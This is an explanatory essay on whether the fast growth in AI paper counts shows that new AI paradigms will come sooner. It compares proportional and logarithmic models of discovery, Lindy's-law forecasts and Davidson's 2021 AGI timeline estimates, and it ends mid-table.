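# Do Growing Paper Counts Measure How Fast New AI Paradigms Are Found?

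## What is being counted, and what a new paradigm is

Since the 1990s the number of research papers on artificial intelligence has grown roughly exponentially, and some forecasters use that growth to estimate when the field's next paradigm will arrive. AI researchers commonly use "paradigm" to mean a shared approach that determines what a field works on and how. Deep learning, in which many-layered networks of simple units learn from data, is one paradigm, and large language models, which learn by predicting text, are another. Researchers disagree about whether AI needs a new paradigm before it can do most of the intellectual work people do. If it doesn't, forecasters can concentrate on how fast the present approach improves. If it does, they have to estimate when somebody will have a new idea, based on only a handful of past paradigms with debatable dates.

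Paper counts are appealing because they are among the few facts about research that go back decades. New paradigms come out of research, and researchers do far more of it each year than they used to, so one might expect the next paradigm to take less time to arrive than the last one did. Testing that argument first requires deciding which papers to count, and the choice makes a surprisingly large difference.

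### The counts and how fast they grow

A single paper can appear in several counts. Its authors may post it on a public server as a preprint, before peer review. They may submit it to a conference, which may accept it. In machine learning, the big conferences have the prestige that journals have in most sciences. A bibliographic database may later index the paper alongside journal articles, book chapters and dissertations from around the world.

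Preprints have multiplied fastest. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), which argues that machine learning researchers should publish their failures, cites a 2023 estimate by Krenn and colleagues that the monthly number of AI preprints was doubling about every 23 months and had passed 4,000. It also cites a much broader count from the 2023 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, in which publications a little more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, to almost 500,000.

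The newest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives about 102,000 AI publications for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, with growth of only 6.3% in the final year. These totals are about half those in the earlier edition because the Index changed its method, not because the field shrank. Since 2025 it has drawn on a different database, OpenAlex, and it now uses an automatic classifier to pick out the English-language computer science papers that concern AI. Stanford HAI also cautions that volume does not measure quality and that indexes miss some research.

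The leading conferences fall in between. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected the papers accepted from 2017 to 2025 by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (machine learning in general), CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language). They avoided the big databases because keyword searches return many peripheral papers. The yearly total rose from 2,445 to about 19,800. Submissions to NeurIPS, the largest of the five, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

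| What is counted | Span | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI preprints per month | up to 2023 | 44% | 23 months | Karl and colleagues, citing Krenn |
| Accepted papers, five conferences | 2017–2025 | 30% | 2.7 years | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| NeurIPS main-track submissions | 2020–2025 | 18% | 4.2 years | NeurIPS |
| AI publications in computer science | 2013–2024 | 9% | 8.2 years | Stanford HAI |
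| All AI publications, older index | 2010–2021 | at least 6.5% | 11 years or less | Karl and colleagues, citing the 2023 AI Index |

Apart from the 23 months, the doubling times assume smooth growth between the first and last year of each span.

If each count keeps growing at the same rate for another ten years, monthly preprints will rise about 37-fold, accepted papers at the five conferences about 14-fold, and Stanford's current index about 2.3-fold. If discoveries increased in exact proportion to papers, a forecaster using preprints would expect new paradigms about sixteen times as often after ten years as a forecaster using the index, even though both used the growth in AI papers.

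Part of the gap arises because the counts cover different parts of the literature. The five conferences accepted 14,399 papers in 2024, under 6% of the publications Stanford HAI counted for that year, so this small, prestigious group can grow much faster than the whole. Another part is probably a change in habit. If researchers who used to send their work straight to a journal start posting it online first, the preprint count rises without any extra research. Teams also differ in which papers they count as AI. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) took eight subject categories from the main preprint server, including computer vision and robotics, and found 3.8 new preprints an hour in 2019, or about 2,800 a month. If that number had then doubled every 23 months, it would have reached nearly 12,000 a month by 2023, far above Krenn's 4,000, so the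 two teams were almost certainly counting different sets of papers.

AI conferences grew more in 2026 than any of the longer trends would have predicted. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 submissions, up 68% from 11,603 the year before, and accepted 5,357, up 45%. ICML (2026) received 24,661 and accepted 6,552. Both figures are about double those for 2025, when Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, a third-party tally, lists 12,107 submissions and 3,260 acceptances. *NeurIPS 2026*, a report by Sokolov and Kogan (2026) for the cloud-computing firm Nebius, lists 7,896 papers accepted to the NeurIPS main track, compared with 5,290 in 2025. (The report's ICML figure is 200 lower than the conference's own, so its NeurIPS figure may be slightly off too.) The proceedings of the first NeurIPS, in 1987, had 90 papers, so the count has doubled about every six years since then. The latest annual rise,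 of nearly half, is about four times the long-run rate.

Even the number of submissions depends on which papers are counted. ICLR (2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 of the 19,525 papers submitted to its 2026 conference, and that the organisers rejected 779 without review for breaking the rules. Only 13,763 got a decision. ICLR therefore accepted 27% of all submissions, or 39% of those that got a decision. A paper that one conference rejects can also go to another, where it counts as a submission again.

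Reviewers filter out weaker papers, but their standards may shift as submissions grow, so accepted papers may not be a better measure than submissions. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of its submissions in 2025, a rate its program chairs describe as on par with earlier years. They maintain that decisions were based on merit and that venue space played a negligible part. If so, good papers have multiplied about as fast as papers in general. But reviewers may instead judge each paper against the rest of that year's batch, in which case roughly a quarter will be accepted however good the batch is. The totals alone can't show which explanation is right.

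### What "paradigm" means

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm begins with an achievement so impressive that a community uses it as a model for which questions to ask, which instruments to trust, and what a good answer looks like. Most research then becomes "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles that the paradigm supplies and that they expect to be solvable, without trying to overthrow it. Results that don't fit, which Kuhn called anomalies, accumulate, and when enough of them remain unresolved for long enough, the field may enter a crisis and adopt a rival paradigm. Kuhn called this change a revolution and insisted that it doesn't simply add to earlier work, because the new paradigm changes what counts as a problem. Critics complained that he used "paradigm"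 in many senses, and in a postscript to the second edition he separated two of them, the whole set of commitments that a community shares and the concrete model solutions from which its students learn.

Kuhn's account gives forecasters a reason to ignore paper counts and a reason to use them. If nearly all papers are normal science, nearly all come from people who are not looking for a new paradigm, and counting them seems irrelevant. But normal science also turns up anomalies, so more of it might bring the next crisis sooner.

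AI writers rarely use "paradigm" in this full sense. Khanbayov and Kurban write of generative paradigms and the paradigm of large language models, and they ask whether publication patterns can reveal a paradigm shift before it happens, but they measure the popularity of topics. Accepted papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to about 2,100 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew smoothly throughout. Khanbayov and Kurban built four warning signs from the abrupt cases, fixed the thresholds on data up to 2021 and tested them on the surges of 2023 to 2025. Of the topics the signs flagged, 27% went on to surge, twice the base rate of 13.5%,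 and the signs caught 63% of all surges. They are useful for screening topics that already have papers, but the forecaster's difficulty is with approaches that have none.

"Paradigm" also has looser uses. When Karl and colleagues call for a "paradigm" in which publishing negative results is normal, the word means little more than a custom.

For forecasting, the relevant sense of "paradigm" lies between Kuhn's and the loosest. A paradigm in this sense is a shared approach that reorganises what a large part of the field does, whether or not it makes older work unintelligible or obsolete. Deep learning and large language models clearly qualify, diffusion models are debatable, and a fashionable topic that fades after three years does not qualify. Any dated list of AI paradigms must also choose whether to date each one from its first proposal, its first convincing success or the year when the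 field switched to it. These dates can be decades apart. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in 1957, more than half a century before neural networks took over the field.

### From papers to discoveries

Tang and colleagues provide an unusually plain example of the inference. They adopt AI publications as their proxy for innovation, define the speed of innovation as how soon the next preprint appears, and report that by this measure the field in 2019 ran more than 148 times as fast as in 1994. If "innovation" just means a new paper, this is true by definition. It becomes a claim about paradigms only with some further assumptions, and it helps to write them as a chain. Papers stand for research effort, meaning the work put into research, usually measured in researcher-years or money. Effort turns into separate attempts, that is, projects that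 test an approach others are not already testing. And some attempts turn into discoveries. As an equation:

discoveries per year = papers per year × (effort ÷ papers) × (separate attempts ÷ effort) × (discoveries ÷ separate attempts)

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. It shows that the simple inference depends on the three ratios staying constant, or at least on their changes offsetting one another. Between 2017 and 2025, accepted papers at the five conferences rose eightfold. If the effort behind each paper, the number of separate attempts per unit of effort, and the chance that an attempt succeeds had each halved over those years, the rate of finding new paradigms would not have changed, and a paper count would not have shown any of the three declines.

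Over the long run, the numbers of AI papers and researchers seem to have grown together. Tang and colleagues found that new researchers were entering AI about 175 times as fast in 2019 as in the 1990s, which is close to the rise in preprints. More recently, conference papers have increased faster than attendance or reviewer numbers. Attendance at NeurIPS a little more than tripled, from 8,008 in 2017 to about 26,400 in 2025, according to the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet, while its accepted papers rose nearly eightfold. At ICLR, the pool of reviewers grew by 18% between 2025 and 2026, while submissions grew by 68%. Neither figure directly counts researchers, because attendance depends on venues and visas, and organisers have to recruit reviewers. Still, both are what one would expect if each paper now took less work.

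Research effort can also grow without producing papers. Stanford HAI reports that universities wrote about 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies about 11%. But of the 95 notable AI models it lists for 2025, companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. The training code for 80 of the 95 has not been released. Much of the work at the frontier may therefore never appear in publication counts.

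Karl and colleagues see the most waste in the step from effort to separate attempts. They argue that, with so many people working on machine learning, even researchers in specialised areas are bound to tackle the same problems and arrive at similar methods. Their example is GoogLeNet and VGG, two well-known image-recognition networks that two teams developed independently at about the same time. They consider failures worse, because most go unpublished and so other people repeat them. A count of papers can therefore be higher than the number of separate attempts, since two papers may amount to one attempt, or lower, since a failed attempt may have no paper.

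On the chance that an attempt succeeds, Karl and colleagues suspect that pressure to publish steers people toward projects unlikely to fail, which would leave speculative ones undone. They present this as a conjecture and have not measured it.

Discoveries can also cause growth in papers. Papers on diffusion models were practically absent from the five conferences before 2021 and multiplied after a 2020 paper made the method work well. Some of the growth in papers therefore comes from researchers rushing to exploit the last discovery, and that part gives forecasters information about the past.

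People hold four different views of what growing paper counts imply. In the proportional model, the rate of discovery rises in proportion to the number of papers per year. In the logarithmic model, each doubling of all the research done so far yields the same expected number of discoveries, so exponential growth in research produces discoveries at a roughly steady rate. A third view is that crowding hinders discovery, because new ideas go unnoticed or untried in a field with too many papers. Others think papers are the wrong thing to count, because new paradigms come mostly from causes outside the literature.

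## The view that more papers mean more chances

If every research project has some chance of producing a breakthrough, a field with more projects should produce breakthroughs more often. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt worked this idea out in detail in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), which describes an economy where firms pay researchers to invent something better than the product now on sale. The inventor takes over the market and keeps it until somebody invents something better. Joseph Schumpeter had already proposed the idea of creative destruction, but according to the economics website VoxEU (2025), it remained largely descriptive for fifty years until Aghion and Howitt turned it into mathematics. They shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics.

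In their model, inventions arrive at random, at an average rate that depends on the amount of research. In the simplest version, n researchers who each produce inventions at rate λ give the economy an average of λn inventions a year, so doubling the number of researchers halves the average wait. A firm in the model does less research if it expects its rivals to do a lot of research soon, because its own invention would soon be replaced. That changes how many researchers firms hire but not how productive each one is, so a forecaster who already knows n can ignore it.

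The proportional model is the same equation with papers in place of researchers:

rate of discovery = k × papers per year

Here k is the average chance that a paper starts a new paradigm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a field publishes 20,000 papers a year and one paper in 200,000 starts a paradigm. If the field stops growing, paradigms arrive once every ten years on average. The median wait is 6.9 years, because a few very long waits pull up the average. If papers instead double every 8.2 years, as AI publications in Stanford's index have, the median falls to 5.5 years. If they double every two years, which is close to the rate for preprints, it falls to 3.5 years.

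If its paper count kept doubling every two years, this field would publish 640,000 papers a year after ten years and, under the model, find more than three new paradigms a year. It's hard to see how any field could reorganise itself every four months, so even a supporter should probably treat strict proportionality as an approximation that works for a few years.

### Do weak papers matter?

Most papers are unimportant, and the extra papers in a fast-growing field may be worse than average. In *Science Is a Strong-Link Problem* (2023), the psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that this matters much less than people think, because science depends on its best results, unlike food safety, which depends on the worst food on sale. In his view, a thousand forgettable papers do little harm if a great one comes along with them.

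This is a good reason not to worry about falling average quality. If a field grows from 20,000 papers a year to 40,000 and the original 20,000 still get written, the field has lost nothing, and each new paper adds some chance of a breakthrough, however small. But this only means that more papers don't slow discovery. Discoveries double when papers double only if the new papers are as likely to start a paradigm as the old ones were. If the people with the most original ideas were already publishing, k will fall as the field grows, possibly almost as fast as the number of papers rises.

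The effect of more papers also depends on what a new idea has to beat. If each paper is a random draw from one pool of ideas, and every idea above some fixed standard becomes a paradigm, twice as many papers give twice as many paradigms, as in the proportional model. But a new approach usually has to displace the one researchers already use. If an idea counts only when it is better than every earlier one, the thousandth paper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting, and the millionth has a one-in-a-million chance. On average, the first thousand papers would then produce about 7.5 record-breaking ideas, and the next 999,000 would produce only about seven more. So the assumption that only the best results matter can lead to the logarithmic model as easily as to the proportional one.

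Another argument is that discoveries could increase faster than papers, because new ideas often combine old ones. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most large language models now use, is an example of such a combination. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that it combined attention mechanisms from 2014 and residual connections from 2015 with 1990s work on why deep networks are hard to train.

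But people have to try the combinations. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this kind of mixing. He concluded that the possible combinations eventually become so numerous that people's capacity to develop them limits growth. Discoveries then depend on research effort again, and having more pairs no longer gives an extra boost.

### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

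In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander responds to people who think that large language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across the board, and that AGI must therefore be a long way off. He thinks that even if they are right about language models, the new paradigm they are waiting for could arrive soon.

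His estimate of how soon comes from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. He had explained the reasoning earlier that month in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, using the example of a geyser. Suppose you know nothing about geysers and pass one with a sign that gives its last eruption as 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be a remarkable coincidence, because you would have arrived at the very end of an enormously long gap. If the sign gives the last eruption as ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. Without any other information, your median guess for the remaining wait should be the time since the last eruption.

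If a years have passed since the last event, the usual formula gives a/(a + t) as the chance of going another t years without a new one. Nine years had passed since the Transformer, so the chance of no comparable paradigm in the next three years is 9/12, and the chance that one arrives is 25%. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. For something as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years and there is a 25% chance within 5.3 years, which he rounds to five. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about how long people who think language models are enough expect to wait for AGI.

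The forecast depends on whether the rule treats the elapsed time as the median remaining wait or the average. Alexander's forecast uses the median, but in the geyser essay he also states the law as a claim about how long a process will continue "on average". *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien civilisations might last, gives a formal version in which the expected remaining life is proportional to the current age. If the average remaining wait is nine years, the formula changes to (a/(a + t))², the median falls to 3.7 years and the 25% point to 1.4. If the median is nine years, the average is infinite, because the formula gives so much probability to extremely long waits. Alexander's median version is therefore the more cautious.

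### Objections and replies

Several commenters at Astral Codex Ten disliked the use of Lindy's law. One called it a statistical argument with a sample of one. Another pointed out that, with Alexander's dates, the rule would have given a median wait of forty years in 2007, shortly before deep learning took off, and one year in 2011. Alexander replied that he wants to know the average time between breakthroughs and would give recent ones more weight, because the pace may have changed.

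That is a sensible goal, but the rule doesn't achieve it, because it uses only the time since the last event and ignores the earlier gaps. The 2007 and 2011 examples are also less damaging to the rule than they look. In 2007 it gave a 7% chance of a breakthrough within three years, and one occurred. In 2011 it gave a 14% chance of waiting at least six more years, and the wait was that long. Both outcomes were unlikely but not absurdly so, and the critic had picked the moments when the rule would look worst.

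The commenters also argued about whether a long wait should make people expect a longer one. If buses come every twenty minutes and you've waited seventeen, one is probably about to arrive. But if you keep defeating an enemy in a video game to get a rare item, and you don't know how rare it is, each failure is a reason to think it's rarer than you hoped. New paradigms are more like the item, since nobody has a timetable for them, though there is some evidence about how often they arrive. One commenter accepted this reasoning about long waits but objected that people who know the dates of earlier AI advances should use them.

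Another commenter suggested treating breakthroughs as repeated random arrivals, as Aghion and Howitt treat inventions. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady but unknown rate, and the only evidence is that one has happened in the last a years. If you start with no view about whether the rate is more like one a year or one a century, the standard Bayesian calculation gives exactly a/(a + t). Lindy's law is then the random-arrivals model with its rate estimated from a single case. The complaint about a sample of one is correct, and the small sample is why the formula's forecast is so widely spread.

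Other objections were about money. One commenter argued that language models absorb nearly all the funding, so a rival approach would have to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, inside universities before anyone else took an interest. Alexander agreed that a new paradigm would more likely come from academia, but he doubted that investors would refuse to fund one, since they often back strange ideas. He also expects the labs to try existing proposals if their current approach stalls. Another commenter listed four well-known researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, who had each raised more than a billion dollars for start-ups meant to pursue other approaches. Someone else replied that nobody really knows what those companies are building. If most new money and papers go into improving language models, k could fall steeply while the paper count keeps rising.

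### Counting papers instead of years

Alexander's essay never mentions papers, but the same formula applies with papers in place of years if discoveries arrive in proportion to papers and nobody knows k. If a field has published A papers since its last paradigm, the chance that the next m papers contain no new paradigm is A/(A + m). The chance of a new paradigm is therefore 25% within the next A/3 papers and 50% within the next A papers.

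That can happen quickly in a growing field. If the number of papers doubles every two years, there have been four and a half doublings in the nine years since the Transformer, and about 96% of all papers were written in that time. In about ten more months, the field will publish a third as many papers as it has since the Transformer, and in just under two years it will publish as many.

The wait is longer when the count grows more slowly. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), who studied long-run progress in AI, found that the numbers of patents and publications double about every ten years. Every row of the table starts from the Transformer and rests on the assumption that the count grows at a constant rate before and after 2026.

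| What the rule counts | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Papers doubling every 10 years (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 2.1 years | 5.5 years |
| Papers doubling every 8.2 years (Stanford HAI's index) | 1.9 years | 5.1 years |
| Papers doubling every 2.7 years (five leading conferences) | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Papers doubling every 2 years (close to the preprint count) | 10 months | 1.9 years |

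The median ranges from under two years to nine, even though the rule and the starting event are the same throughout. The data on past paradigms have almost no effect on the answer because they include only one paradigm. The answer depends on the choice of clock, which the rule doesn't specify.

Alexander has himself argued against measuring history only in years, because a short period can contain a large share of what has happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), he replied to Freddie deBoer, who had argued that a lifetime is such a tiny fraction of human history that people should be slow to think theirs is special. Alexander guessed from a paper on productivity that about 35% of all productivity growth had happened in deBoer's lifetime, or 15% on a logarithmic scale.

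Forecasters had already tried this change of clock on AI. They called the rule "Copernican", after the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special position. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used it in 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, to give a 75% chance that the wall would be gone by 1993. It fell in 1989. In *Greatest Lower Bound for AGI*, an online discussion, one participant applied the rule to the 62 years since AI research began in 1956 and got a 50% chance of AGI within another 62. He then treated himself as a random member of the field instead of an observer at a random moment in its history. With the field doubling every five years, he got AGI by about 2030. He counted people rather than papers, and the doubling time was an assumption.

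An earlier version of the forecast, from 2015, did use paper counts. It took its growth figures from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The number of AI publications had at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, but from 1995 to 2010 it grew by only about 50% every five years, or doubled every eight and a half years. The forecaster assumed a five-year doubling time because neural networks had recently boomed, which gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2020. With the slower rate, the same calculation moves that date to 2023 or 2024.

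The passing of 2020 is weak evidence about the method, since a 50% forecast should fail half the time. A more serious problem is that the rule estimates when a process will end, and growth in research can end because the money runs out or because the research succeeds. A participant in the later discussion objected that the argument would give roughly the same answer for any event that ends a period that began in the last century.

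MIRI considered funding, computing power and quality-adjusted researcher-years more relevant than calendar years. It also warned that counts of papers and journals might be much less informative than a close look at the research. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counted researcher-years in a 2021 forecast.

### What growth in researchers does to the forecast

Alexander mentions the number of researchers only to answer the worry that the easy ideas go first, which would make each paradigm harder to find than the last. He writes that fields also gain researchers over time, and the two effects usually cancel, so advances come at roughly constant intervals. He doesn't claim that discoveries keep pace with the size of the field. He thinks AI will do better than the usual pattern because its number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and will grow faster still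 once AI systems contribute to the research. He therefore treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

If the proportional model were right, advances in an ordinary field would not come at constant intervals. The number of scientists has historically doubled about every 15 years, according to figures from the historian Derek de Solla Price that MIRI cites, so the rate of advances should have doubled about every 15 years too. Alexander's remark about constant intervals implies that k usually falls about as fast as research grows.

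Whether AI is an exception depends partly on how fast it has grown. Alexander gives no figure for researchers. Preprints have multiplied far faster than Price's scientists, but the ten-year doubling that Douglas and Verstyuk found is only moderately faster.

His two claims are consistent under the logarithmic model, where advances come at a rate proportional to the growth rate of research. A field that doubles every two years would make advances five times as often as one that doubles every ten, but the pace would not keep increasing unless the growth rate kept rising. The best-known recent argument that growth in AI research will bring the next paradigm sooner therefore supports the proportional model less than it first appears to.

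## The view that ideas get harder to find

The logarithmic model comes from economists who study long-run growth. In theories such as Aghion and Howitt's, the economy grows faster in step with the number of researchers. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the United States had gained enormous numbers of researchers over the 20th century without growing any faster. He proposed a more general equation:

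dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of technology, which for Jones meant the productivity of the whole economy, and dA/dt is how much it rises in a year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that converts their work into progress. A^φ is the effect of past progress on what a researcher can do now. If φ is zero, a researcher adds the same amount to A every year, however advanced technology already is. A positive φ means earlier discoveries help, perhaps by providing better tools. A negative φ means each researcher adds less to A as technology advances, perhaps because the easy ideas are gone.

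If φ were 1, doubling A would double what each researcher adds to it, and a fixed number of researchers could keep raising A by the same percentage every year. Jones concluded that φ must be below 1, though it can still be positive. If φ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A lets each researcher add twice as much as before, but that is half as large a percentage of A. When economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, they usually mean this fall in percentage terms, and some of their critics object to measuring it that way.

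### How growing research produces a steady rate of discovery

Dividing Jones's equation by A^φ and adding up all past years links technology to R, the total number of researcher-years so far:

A = k × R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

Here k is another constant. When R rises by 1%, A rises by a factor of 1.01^m. That is a gain of 2.01% when φ is 0.5 (so m is 2), 1% when φ is zero, and about 0.5% when φ is −1. The percentage gain depends on φ but not on how much research the field has already done, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 raises A by the same percentage as going from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000.

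A forecaster also needs to link technology to discoveries. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson assumed that each 1% rise in A had the same chance of producing AGI. The same assumption about paradigms gives the logarithmic model, in which every doubling of R brings the same expected number of paradigms, c. If research doubles every ten years and c is 1, the field finds one paradigm per decade on average, even though it does 512 times as much research in the tenth decade as in the first. If yearly research then stopped growing, the next doubling of R would take about 14 years and the one after that about 29.

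Davidson also considered the proportional model, in which every researcher-year has the same chance of success. It follows from Jones's equation if φ is exactly 1, but he saw no evidence for that value. It also follows if φ is zero and equal additions to A, instead of equal percentage increases, have equal chances of success. He doubted this too, because it implies that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent with each further 1% of progress, and his impression was that they don't. He also disliked that, when research is growing exponentially, the proportional model puts most of the probability in a short period, so a forecaster might think AGI much more likely to arrive after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. And if a thousand years of growing effort had failed, a forecaster using the model would still be as hopeful about the next year as ever.

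Under the logarithmic model, a paper count adds nothing to a forecast based on the calendar if the literature grows at a steady exponential rate. The literature then doubles at regular intervals, so counting doublings amounts to counting years. A forecaster who applies Lindy's law to doublings of the literature since the Transformer gets the same nine-year median wait that Alexander got from the calendar, whether the literature doubles every two years or every ten. Counting individual papers gave medians of 1.9 and 5.5 years for those two growth rates.

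Only a change in the growth rate affects the median, and the effect takes time. Suppose a count that had always doubled every 8.2 years, like Stanford's index, began doubling every 2.7 years, like accepted papers at the five conferences. The median would fall from nine years to about six, rather than to three as the ratio of the two growth rates might suggest, because the total would take years to start growing as fast as the annual count.

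### The arithmetic of records

There is a way to reach the logarithmic model without any economics. When papers are equal draws from one pool and an idea counts only if it beats every earlier one, the nth paper has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The expected number of records among N papers is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

Doubling the number of papers adds about 0.69 records (the natural logarithm of 2), whether the field grows from 1,000 papers to 2,000 or from one million to two million. A record comes about every 12 years if the literature doubles every 8.2 years, and about every four years if it doubles every 2.7 years. The result doesn't depend on how common brilliant ideas are, because only their ranking matters. The economist Samuel Kortum used a related model in 1997 to explain how research had grown so much while the number of patents stayed roughly level.

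Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, let us check the formula roughly. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) covers 1,552 records, meaning improvements on the best previous result, across 435 benchmarks. That is about 3.6 per benchmark, the number expected from 20 equal draws. But benchmark results aren't equal draws, since researchers usually start from the best existing method. If each generation draws from a better pool than the last, records come more often than the formula predicts. A record also isn't necessarily a new paradigm, because an idea can beat the old best by a tiny margin and change nothing else.

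### Evidence from the wider economy

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress with research effort in several industries. They defined research productivity as a technology's percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. They usually estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker.

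Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper gives the average fall in research productivity as 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for major crop yields. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the publicly traded American companies in their sample, by about 10% a year on average.

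For medicine, they measured effort by counting scientific publications and clinical trials, so this case is a direct test of paper counts. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay in the economics of innovation newsletter What's New Under the Sun, reports that a constant number of publications or trials sometimes brought constant or increasing gains in years of life saved, mostly before 1990, but that in the long run each additional year of life took more papers and more trials.

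Bloom and colleagues considered an objection that is especially relevant to paradigms. Researchers may exhaust one line of technology after another and still find new lines as easily as ever, as when engineers moved from steam power to electricity and later to semiconductors. Studies of single technologies would miss this. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at the extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing line and all growth comes from new ones. The economy's growth rate would then show how fast researchers were finding them. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so productivity by this measure has fallen 41-fold. This is evidence against an inexhaustible supply of new lines, but it is indirect, because Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of new lines from economic growth instead of counting them.

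### Evidence from machine learning

In a 2020 master's thesis on machine learning, Tamay Besiroglu measured progress on 93 benchmarks and measured effort by the number of different authors publishing in each area. What's New Under the Sun reports that effort in computer vision rose about tenfold but progress did not visibly speed up, and that the results were similar for language processing and for learning on graphs (networks of linked items). Besiroglu estimated that research productivity was falling by between 4% and 26% a year, which means it would halve in 17 years at the slowest rate and in a little over two years at the fastest.

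In his model, past results make new ones easier to get, but when many researchers work at once, some of them do the same thing. Falling productivity means that earlier results didn't help enough to keep each researcher's percentage contribution constant.

Economists usually represent stepping on toes by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ, below 1. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers working at once make only twice as much progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, combine the two effects into one number:

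r = λ/(1 − φ)

When research effort grows at a steady exponential rate, technology eventually grows r times as fast. Stepping on toes therefore slows progress, but steady growth in research still produces a steady rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues cite surveys of earlier estimates that found fairly strong toe-stepping.

They also found a serious problem with estimates of this kind. When they tried to explain progress using measures of research effort, often none of the measures fitted the data significantly better than assuming that research effort had no effect. The data therefore often can't show whether papers, authors or money would be the best measure for a forecaster to use, though this doesn't mean that research is useless.

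Researchers may also need to learn more before they can contribute, which would make new work take more effort. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a 2024 analysis of AI papers published from 1983 to 2023, found that the average paper had gained both authors and references, and that prominent preprints had gained even more. If each paper takes more people, total effort has grown faster than the paper count. But each person may also be an author on more papers than before, and longer reference lists may just mean that there is more to cite.

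### Davidson's forecast of 2021

Davidson's forecast shows how little a fast-growing paper count changes the predicted date of AGI if the forecaster accepts the logarithmic model. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much research people had done and that it hadn't yet succeeded. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, so his figures are now mainly useful as a worked example.

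He began by treating each calendar year since 1956, when the field began, as a trial that might have produced AGI. The traditional method is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 failures, it gives a 20% chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036. But as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, when the field was founded the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

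Davidson replaced that 50% with 1 in 300, after looking at how often ambitious research fields had achieved their central aims. In his main version, the chance of success in the next t years after n years of failure is

t/(299 + n + t)

For 16 years after 64 failures, this is 16/379, or 4.2%.

Without the 299, the formula is Lindy's law, which gives 16/80, or 20%. Davidson warned against that kind of reasoning because it ignores what people know before they start counting. For example, a month-old building will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do. The starting chance of a new paradigm should be much higher than 1 in 300 a year, since AI has already had several in 70 years.

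He then redefined a trial as a 1% rise in total researcher-years, in line with the logarithmic model. To set the chance of success per trial, he assumed that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, the long-run rate for American research in Bloom and colleagues' data. He chose the chance so that, in such a field, the new trials give the same forecast as calendar years. A faster-growing field has more trials each year and so a higher forecast.

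Davidson had no direct figures for the growth in AI researchers, so he relied mainly on Stanford's 2019 AI Index, which found that peer-reviewed AI papers had increased by 11.4% a year over two decades. At 11% growth, each year of AI research counts for about two and a half years of research in a typical field. The 64 years of failure become 159, the next 16 become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%.

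| Assumed annual growth in AI research | Where the figure comes from | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
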